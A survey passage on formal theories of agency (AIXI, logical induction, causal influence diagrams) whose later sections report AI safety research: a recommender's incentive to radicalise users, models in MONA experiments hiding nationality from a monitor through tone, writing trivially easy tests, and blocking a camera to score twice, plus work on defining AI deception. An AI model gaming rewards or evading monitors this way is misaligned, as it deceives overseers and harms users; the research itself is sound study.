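Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 lecture that Kolmogorov's theory of the shortest program, one of AIXI's ingredients, explains why training on unlabelled data works. But he gave the lecture five years after the first GPT model. There is no documented case of a developer deriving the design of a major language model from AIXI. The evidence so far suggests that people noticed the resemblance between AIXI and language models only after the models had been built.

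A few experiments start from the theory. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to see whether the networks would learn to predict as Solomonoff's method does. Since 2006 Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a large sample of Wikipedia, with the size of the decompression program counted towards the total file size. The winning entries are good compressors, but they haven't become the basis of general AI systems.

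### A ceiling for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* examines how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper limit of a scale of intelligence, with human-level AI (AGI) and superintelligence (ASI) somewhere below it. This supports the modest conclusion that nothing in the theory makes human intelligence a natural stopping point. It doesn't show how far any real system is below the limit, because nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a language model's.

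They say that they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally. Their working definition of superintelligence does not require a prior over programs. It describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

AIXI has a larger role in Genewein and colleagues' argument that current methods could lead to superintelligence. They argue that if training on text approximates Solomonoff's method, and planning approximates the rest of AIXI, there may be no fundamental theoretical obstacle to superintelligence. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and note that today's models still struggle with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. AIXI also assumes unlimited computing, so it is little help in predicting how quickly a particular network will improve with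 ten times as much. To predict the pace of progress, they rely on measured trends in hardware, spending and algorithms, and estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They say readers can skip the more technical parts of the chapter on AIXI.

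## Logical induction

AIXI has unlimited time to work out the consequences of its hypotheses, but real reasoners are often unsure of things they could in principle calculate. Someone who has never calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should presumably think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. The rules of arithmetic determine the digit, so anyone who is certain of those rules must give a probability of 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. The theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

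Logical uncertainty is doubt that more thinking could remove without any new observation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities to unproved claims and revise them as proofs are found. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies AI safety.

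### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 0.30 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, while a slow "deductive process", such as a program that searches through ever longer proofs, adds to a list of theorems. Traders look for mistakes in the prices.

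Suppose a claim is priced at $0.30 and its negation at $0.60, so a trader can buy one share of each for $0.90. Exactly one is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains $0.10. The trader doesn't need to know which is true, or even what the claim is about. The gain counts even if nobody ever proves either one, because under the rules the trader's shares have a value in every combination of truth values still consistent with the known theorems, and the pair is worth $1 in all of them.

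A single gain of this kind does not count as exploiting the market. A trader exploits the market only if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. This would happen if the prices stayed at 0.30 and 0.60 and the trader bought a pair every day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. A set of daily prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

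The limit on traders' computing time allows uncertainty about logical facts. In the Dutch book argument for ordinary probability, the bookmaker may know any logical fact, so an agent that assigns the digit a 10% probability can lose to a bookmaker who has looked it up. Under the new criterion, prices only have to prevent traders with limited computing time from repeatedly finding profitable patterns.

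Traders must also respond smoothly to prices. Consider the claim "The price of this claim is below 0.50 today." If the price is below 0.50, the claim is true and worth buying; otherwise it is false and worth selling. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.50 trades at every price, while one that switches gradually has a price at which it does neither.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

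The algorithm has three parts:

1. List the traders. The algorithm goes through every pairing of a computer program with a time limit, such as *n*² + 5 steps. Each pair is a trader that places whatever valid orders the program produces in time. On day *n*, the first *n* traders take part.
2. Cap their budgets. The algorithm runs each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget. It then combines all the orders into those of one "trading firm", halving the weight for each step down the list and for each extra dollar of budget. The whole firm can never lose more than $2.
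3. Search for prices. The algorithm tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2^−*n* dollars that day, whichever claims turn out to be true. Because the firm's orders change smoothly with the prices, a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that such a list exists.

With two simple traders, the resulting price is a weighted average of the prices at which each would order nothing. Suppose the first orders 0.8 − *p* shares of a claim when its price is *p*, so it buys below 0.80 and sells above. The second orders 0.2 − *p*. If the first has twice the weight, the firm's order is proportional to 2(0.8 − *p*) + (0.2 − *p*) = 1.8 − 3*p*, which is zero at a price of 0.60.

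The proof that the algorithm works is short. The firm's total gain can't exceed $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. If any trader on the list could gain without limit, so could the firm, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and its other members can lose at most $2 in total. So no trader on the list, which includes every efficient trader, can gain without limit.

Unlike AIXI, this method is computable, but it is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues give no definite running time, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. Even with prices in whole cents, there are more than 10^200 possible lists of prices for 100 claims.

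No program can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate, either. Suppose one could give deadlines by which the price of any provable claim would permanently exceed 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. The price of an unprovable claim levels off below 1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. A computer could then determine whether a given claim is provable by waiting for a proof or a missed deadline, but logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can do this for every claim of arithmetic.

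### What the theorems guarantee

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof, which describes a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem were false. For example, the price of every claim must converge. If a price kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60, gaining 0.20 each time. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Provable claims end at 1, refutable claims end at 0, and claims that the axioms leave undecided end in between.

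A reasoner can easily get provable claims right in the limit by pricing every claim at 0 until a proof arrives and then switching to 1. The more impressive theorem shows that a logical inductor recognises patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes ten times as long as the one before. Anyone can quickly write down the claim that run *n* will output 0, 1 or 2, and can prove it by waiting for the run to finish. For all large enough *n*, a logical inductor prices the *n*th claim close to 1 by day *n*, long before the run is over. If these prices kept falling below 0.90, a trader could buy shares, wait for the proofs and gain at least 0.10 each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.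 The theorem gives no date by which the prices will reflect the pattern.

When there is no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the prices match the frequencies. If the distant digits of π have no such pattern, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 0.10.

A logical inductor is a computer program, so some mathematical claims are about its own prices. For claims of the form "The price of this claim on day *n* is below 0.80", the prices approach 0.80 so closely that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side they will fall on. Another theorem concerns self-trust. Even if a claim looks unlikely today, its probability today, conditional on its price later exceeding 0.95, is at least about 0.95. This holds only approximately, and only after enough days. It was still notable because Kurt Gödel and others had shown that formal proof systems can't have strong forms of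 self-trust.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from this kind of reasoning. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow from the criterion. Few theories of agency get so many results from a single condition. The algorithm lacks three of the properties: it isn't efficient, it can't concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, and it doesn't become certain of a general law by seeing all its instances. No computable method could have this last property and also have fully consistent limits. It is not known whether the algorithm has the remaining two of the 17.

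The theory is weaker on uniqueness, because many different sets of prices satisfy the criterion and they can disagree for any finite length of time. The definition of an efficient trader is also a matter of convenience. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a post by one of the theory's inventors, calls this choice "rather arbitrary", although its main theorem is that an inductor for one limit on computing time contains inductors for others. Andrew Critch, a coauthor of the paper, compared the theory with expected utility theory and probability theory in slides for a 2016 talk on *Logical Induction*. He gave short lists of axioms for the other two, but put three question marks in place of axioms for logical uncertainty.

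### Reception and early hopes

The mathematician Yuan (2016) responded quickly in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the n-Category Café blog. Yuan called the criterion "surprisingly useful" and hoped it would explain the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians make about conjectures.

The philosopher David Corfield was more doubtful. He said that mathematicians get much of their confidence from analogies, and gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, which most experts came to believe after William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture with evidence of its own. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor will use any analogy between two lists of claims if an efficient program can write out the lists. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically" but wasn't sure that many real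 analogies take that form. Corfield's doubt seems justified, because noticing which claims to put on the two lists is most of a mathematician's work, and the algorithm finds such lists only by trying every possible program.

Critch wrote in his slides that he had not expected a solution like this for at least a decade. He concluded that other philosophical questions about AI might also be solvable with mathematics, so the result affected his views on which research was worth trying as well as on logical uncertainty.

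In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI safety research, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. The next year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) lists among the main reasons a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the foundation had previously found nobody of that standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. The review is better evidence than praise from colleagues, but it is one person's opinion, and the foundation was using it to judge technical quality, not usefulness.

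Garrabrant and colleagues made modest claims about usefulness. They called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compared it to Solomonoff's incomputable method of prediction, which resembles many practical methods that combine the advice of several predictors. They hoped that logical induction would lead to similar practical methods for reasoning about logic. They expected that economists and game theorists could immediately use logical inductors in place of omniscient agents. They also hoped that designers could eventually give better guarantees for AI systems that reason about themselves.

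### Decisions, games and debates

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices, which a theory of belief alone doesn't determine. Their agent considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. It tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones whose recommendations earn at least the predicted reward.

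Suppose an agent can repeatedly choose between a guaranteed 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is odd. Two hypotheses both favor the bet, but one estimates an average payoff of 90 cents and the other 50. After enough tests, the average payoff is clearly below the first estimate but consistent with the second. The agent takes the bet without needing a probability for any particular digit. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which describes the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they play a game together. Folk theorems usually allow many outcomes, so they are of limited help in predicting which one will occur.

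Logical induction could also help agents that can read each other's source code. FairBot, a well-known design, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove in the time available that the other agent will cooperate. It can't act on strong but incomplete evidence. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a logical inductor could assign a probability to the claim "the other agent cooperates" and keep updating it while the search for a proof continues. The survey presents this as a precise model for agents with limited computing power, but most questions about how such agents would behave are still open.

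Using logical inductors in a theory of decision faces a more basic obstacle. If an agent is a fixed computer program that will choose action A, the claim "this program chooses B" is mathematically false, and the probability the inductor assigns to it falls towards 0. But to compare the two actions, the agent has to estimate what would happen if it chose B. While the probability is still above 0, the inductor's estimate may well be sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees it. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy instead of judging each action separately, needs such estimates. Some versions rely on logical inductors, but the theory has no documented practical use either.

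Another line of work replaces the market's accounting rules. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), co-written by Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty but proposes an alternative that resembles a debate. To settle a bet that for every *x* there is a larger *y* with a certain property, one player picks an *x* to try to refute the claim, and the other tries to find a suitable *y*. Anyone can then check the result. AI safety researchers have proposed similar debates between AI systems, judged by a person, but those proposals don't depend on logical induction.

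*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, names two things that logical induction lacks and a more useful theory would need: an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do, and a usable estimate of how much computing a task will take. A theory with both could replace some machine learning experiments by predicting their results.

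### Betting against forecasters

People have used the trade at 0.30 and 0.60 to test language models. They can check whether a model's election forecasts are consistent with each other before the votes are counted, when it is too early to check their accuracy. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this approach for models that may be better than any human judge. They found, for example, that a chess engine could give opposite evaluations of two equivalent positions.

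*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could gain from it. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A trader who sells the model one share of each collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, gaining at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues automated the process, from writing related questions to calculating the gains, and found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. This makes the test useful, but a consistent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its negation would pass the simplest test.

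These tests don't need logical induction. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities are consistent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite his work as a source of their criterion. The tests use none of what they added, such as the growing list of theorems and the competition between all efficient traders. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, built a very similar test directly on de Finetti's theorem. Using forecasts about stock returns, they found that irrelevant details in a question could increase a model's inconsistency tenfold. Sudhir's other paper shows that he knew logical induction well and admired it, so it may have influenced the tests that he and Paleka developed, but the tests and logical induction are better described as separate developments of de Finetti's work.

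### Could gradient descent train one?

Programmers have implemented the algorithm to explain it, as Alex Flint did in Python in 2022. But there is no documented case of anyone using a full logical inductor for a practical task, or of an AI theorem prover that depends on one.

Wyeth doubts that logical induction will be essential to understanding real AI systems. Nearly all modern machine learning uses gradient descent, which improves a model by making many small adjustments to its parameters, and he finds it hard to see a version of logical induction that could be trained this way. The algorithm depends on listing separate programs, and a program usually can't be made slightly better by changing it slightly. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment that would test this. They proposed using gradient descent to find approximate prices for a small set of fast traders in a limited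 subject, but didn't know whether it would work.

The closest attempt came ten years later, when Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, fine-tuned small language models with a penalty equal to the gain a trader could make from their answers. The idea of traders with limited powers comes from logical induction, but Dragonevskiy places the training method in a separate tradition of training models to answer consistently.

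One of the traders' two strategies compared a claim with its negation. The other compared answers to the same question asked as yes-or-no in Russian and as true-or-false in English. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost about 15 cents per dollar staked on the second strategy, which corresponds to a difference of 0.30 between its probabilities. A model with 7 billion parameters was nearly consistent about capital cities but very inconsistent about mountain heights and river lengths.

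In the first training experiment, half the runs went wrong. Some models learned to give everything a probability of 0.5, and others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but bore little relation to the truth. Dragonevskiy then added a second penalty for wrong answers to questions with known answers.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with both penalties |
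|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gain from a claim and its negation, per dollar | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average gain from two formats, per dollar | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| New factual questions answered correctly | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The figures in the last two columns are averages over ten runs. In a test without traders, the penalty for wrong answers reduced the first kind of gain to 0.118 but didn't reduce the second, so most of the improvement came from the traders. In another experiment, a small neural network learned to find profitable trades without being told which ones were valid, and put 75% of its money on real opportunities.

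This partly answers Wyeth, since gradient descent can evidently train a model to withstand a few simple traders. But Dragonevskiy chose the kinds of trade in advance and used questions with known logical relationships. A logical inductor has to withstand every efficient trader and pick up patterns that nobody specified. The theorems about convergence, early learning and self-trust do not apply to the trained models. The method was also less reliable at a larger scale. In one of four runs with 7 billion parameters, the model answered only 51% of factual questions correctly after training, about the same as guessing.

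## Causal influence diagrams

No computer is fast enough to run a full logical inductor, but anyone can analyse a small causal influence diagram with a pencil. The diagram, which shows what an agent has an incentive to do, has three kinds of node:

- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are things outside the agent's direct choice, such as the weather.
- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices.
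- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities the agent tries to maximise.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the variable the arrow comes from before choosing. The arrows never form a loop.

In the diagram for the walker with the umbrella, one arrow runs from rain to the morning sky and another from the sky to the decision. Arrows also run from rain and from the decision to the walker's comfort, which is the utility node. The diagram doesn't show the numbers, such as the 0.6 chance of rain.

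### A tool for decision analysts

Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. They wanted to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected. The usual tool, a decision tree, has a separate branch for every combination of events, and there were too many combinations. A tree for ten yes-or-no events has 1,024 branches and needs 1,023 probabilities. If each event depends directly on at most two others, an influence diagram of the same events has ten nodes and needs at most 40 probabilities.

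The analysts only wanted smaller trees, but they found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. Howard and Matheson's original manuscript, *Influence Diagrams* (printed in a journal in 2005), presents this as the main attraction. Its claim is about convenience more than elegance, since it describes a form that computers can process and that people "in all walks of life" can understand.

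Practitioners adopted influence diagrams, though nobody seems to have counted how many did. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, call the diagrams "ubiquitous", though they invented them. Buede (2005), in *Influence Diagrams: A Practitioner's Perspective*, finds them "almost as critical as a laptop computer" for work with clients. Horvitz (2005), the guest editor of the issue that printed the manuscript, is more measured in *Special Issue on Graph-Based Representations*, noting that decision trees remained popular. Analytica, a commercial modelling program, has used influence diagrams since the 1990s, and safety engineers use a version to estimate the chance of human error. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, credits them with a substantial impact on AI research.

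### The value of information

The value of information is how much an agent's best expected utility rises if it can observe a variable before choosing. Looking at the sky raises the walker's expected utility from 5 to 5.75, so the observation is worth 0.75. A perfect forecast would raise expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the forecast would be worth 2.

Those figures require probabilities and utilities. The diagram alone is enough to tell whether a variable could be worth anything:

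1. Draw an arrow from the variable to the decision, as if the agent could observe it.
2. Find every route from the variable to a utility node that the decision affects, ignoring the direction of the arrows.
3. Cross out any route that passes through the decision or through something else the agent observes, unless two arrows meet head to head there.
4. Cross out any route on which two arrows meet head to head at a node, unless the agent observes that node or one of its effects.
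5. If any route is left, the variable can have value.

The sky passes the test because of the route from sky to rain to comfort. If the walker could already feel the rain, that route would go through something observed, and seeing the sky would not help. The exception for arrows that meet head to head covers cases like a wet pavement, which either rain or a sprinkler can cause. Asking whether the sprinkler was on helps someone work out whether it rained, but only if they have seen the wet pavement.

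Earlier researchers had proved that any variable that fails this test is worthless. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the first correct proof of the converse for a single decision. If a variable passes, some choice of numbers gives it positive value, so no test that uses only the diagram can be sharper.

### Predicting what a system will try to change

The diagrams had been used to advise decision-makers. Tom Everitt and his colleagues at DeepMind used them to predict how a machine learning system trained to maximise some objective would behave. Their work began with *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019).

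Decision analysts already had the concept of the value of control, the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable. Dry weather would raise the walker's expected utility from 5.75 to 10, so the walker would pay a lot for it. But the value of control doesn't predict anything the walker will do here, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. Everitt and colleagues wanted a concept that applies only to variables the agent can influence.

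They called it an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision *d*,

E[*U* with *X* set as *d* would have set it] ≠ E[*U*],

where E is the expected value given what the agent observes and *U* is its utility. On the left, *X* takes the value it would have had after *d*, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on *X* matters to its utility.

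A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. This short graphical test can rule out an incentive whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If the path exists, the test shows only that some probabilities and utilities would create an incentive, not necessarily the real ones.

### The content recommender

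Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. So there is a path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

and the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks.

Suppose a moderate user would click on 50 of 100 calm posts and 40 of 100 angry ones. But seeing angry posts makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 80 of 100 angry posts. The policy that gets the most clicks is therefore to show angry posts. If the user's opinions had stayed moderate, as they would have with calm posts, the same angry posts would have gotten 40 clicks instead of 80. The system therefore gains 40 clicks by changing the user's opinions.

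In the proposed redesign, engineers train a separate model to predict what the original user would click on, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks rather than actual clicks. Opinions no longer lead to a utility node, so the recommender has no incentive to influence them. Calm posts now get a reward of 50 and angry posts 40, so the system shows calm ones.

The redesign removes the reward for changing users' opinions, but their opinions can still change. If a moderate user would click on 55 of 100 angry posts, the redesigned system would still show angry posts, and the user would become angry. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition ignores side effects.

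A designer could probably have thought of this redesign without a diagram. The other main example is less obvious. A university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and grades. Race has no value of information once the predictor knows the school, but the best predictions can still depend on race, because a student of another race might have gone to a different school. The diagram separates these two properties, which are easy to confuse. Removing the school from the inputs ends this dependence, but then race becomes valuable information, and any new input that correlates with race could bring the problem back.

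In 2021 Everitt and colleagues called the framework "clear, useful, and unified" and listed six papers that had applied it to problems such as interruption and reward tampering. Four of the six shared an author with the 2021 paper. James Fox and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python package for working with the diagrams. Software helps with diagrams that have dozens of nodes, but the recommender diagram is small enough to trace by hand.

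### MONA

A more substantial product is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method for AI systems (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. MONA addresses multi-step reward hacks, in which early steps set up a later payoff.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which also counts expected later rewards, MONA trains each action to maximise only

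current reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from an action through every later state to the later rewards, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. In MONA's diagram, the only utility nodes for an action are its current reward and its approval. Because no path through a later state reaches either one, a proof of a few lines shows that the agent has no incentive to set up later hacks.

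But the training formula shows the same thing, since it leaves out later rewards. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain the method in plain words in an Alignment Forum post, and trace the idea of approval to Paul Christiano's earlier proposals. So the diagrams mostly illustrated the point, though they may have helped people find it. Farquhar had already written about incentives with Everitt, and the paper describes the recommender redesign as a special case of MONA.

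The experiments tested whether removing the incentive changes what systems learn. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it scored about 70%, the best possible score without using nationality.

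In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on hidden tests.

The third task was a small grid on which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results:

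| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The top two rows come from data the original researchers released. The last row is Heath's best result with a less reliable overseer. That agent usually failed the task altogether, probably because it trained for only 1,536 steps instead of about a million. This result is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe, since an agent that has learned very little won't have learned to cheat.

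The graphical test could have been useful in another version of the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the score of its decision as approval. The hints about nationality came back. A diagram of this set-up has a path from the rewritten text through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the test correctly shows that an incentive to influence that decision is possible.

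The theorem covers only incentives, so a system may still find a hack by chance or pursue goals that its training didn't directly reward. It still has an incentive to fool the overseer about the current step. MONA also keeps the system from learning brilliant moves that no overseer would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

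### Agents, deception and effort

A modeller has to know which part of a system makes decisions before drawing a decision node. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way with probability 0.25. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start heading left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it won't move in response if the pipe gets wider.

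An algorithm uses experiments like these to work out which variables are decisions and utilities. The definition requires causal models because it is about what would happen after an intervention. Surprisingly, it implies that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would keep doing the same thing if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Likewise, the process of training a neural network usually counts as an agent, while the frozen network it produces usually doesn't.

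*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm's output depends on how the modeller writes the model. The algorithm finds an agent if the location of the cheese has its own "mechanism" variable, but not if the modeller describes essentially the same situation without such variables. The paper proposes a continuous measure that uses ordinary causal networks and avoids this problem.

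Researchers have also used causal games, which are influence diagrams with several players, to define deception. Francis Ward and colleagues define it roughly as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that one doesn't believe oneself. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses an account of intention in which an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, a player who is sometimes weak always defends, because the opponent attacks anyone who retreats. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would be content to retreat when weak, so the player defends in order to prevent an attack. The idea is old in philosophy, but a causal game makes it possible to check what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed.

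The diagrams did much less for tests of goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

One task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. The researchers first test how accurately a model measures a single block, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 0.5.

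They tested eight models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now far out of date, so the method matters more than the scores. The definition uses policies and rewards but no diagram, so its connection to causal influence diagrams is mainly that Everitt worked on both. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that failure may come from a lack of ability, and supplements behavioural tests by looking for information about the goal in a model's internal activations.

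### Theorems about world models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This result is close to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper on the good regulator theorem.

The walker illustrates the proof. An observer knows the walker's utilities, which imply that he takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.5, but doesn't know that chance. Suppose a wizard announces that with probability *q* he will force the day to be dry, and that otherwise he will leave the weather alone. If the usual chance of rain is *p*, it is now (1 − *q*)*p*. The observer raises *q* and finds that the walker stops taking the umbrella at *q* = 1/6. At that point (5/6)*p* = 0.5, so the observer can infer that *p* = 0.6.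 With many variables, an observer can use the same method to learn how the variables, including ones the agent never observes, cause one another.

The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility, as in diagnosis or forecasting;
- the agent does well after every change of a very broad kind to any variable, and knows what changed;
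- the best decision depends on the environment.

It also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop the first assumption. The second, that the agent copes with every possible change, is much more demanding because no real agent does. They expect less robust agents to have learned less complete models.

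In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose a robot must commit to one of two goals: that a door sticks at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or that it sticks more often. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. If it switches from "more often" to "at most *k*" at around *k* = 30 as *k* increases, the door sticks about 30% of the time.

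In general, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Its policy then determines each transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 with 51 steps and 0.035 with 501. So an agent that can do long tasks must have an accurate model, even if it often fails at them. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needn't have one, and the paper proves that its choices may not constrain the probabilities at all.

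This theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules don't change and where the agent can reach any state from any other. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents violated the theorem's competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that can't see everything.

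The probabilities in Savage's theorem may be wildly wrong, but Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds, so its model must be approximately true. They prove that the agent's policy contains the information in this model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The 2024 theorem is stated in terms of causal influence diagrams, and its proof depends on how the diagrams represent interventions. The 2025 theorem is about Markov decision processes without rewards and uses no influence diagrams. It is easier to apply to AI agents because it allows actions to change the environment, as theirs usually do.

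### Drawing the right diagram

All the graphical tests assume that the diagram is correct, and a single missing arrow can reverse a test's result. Kenton and colleagues say that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that their mistakes can carry over into the safety analysis.

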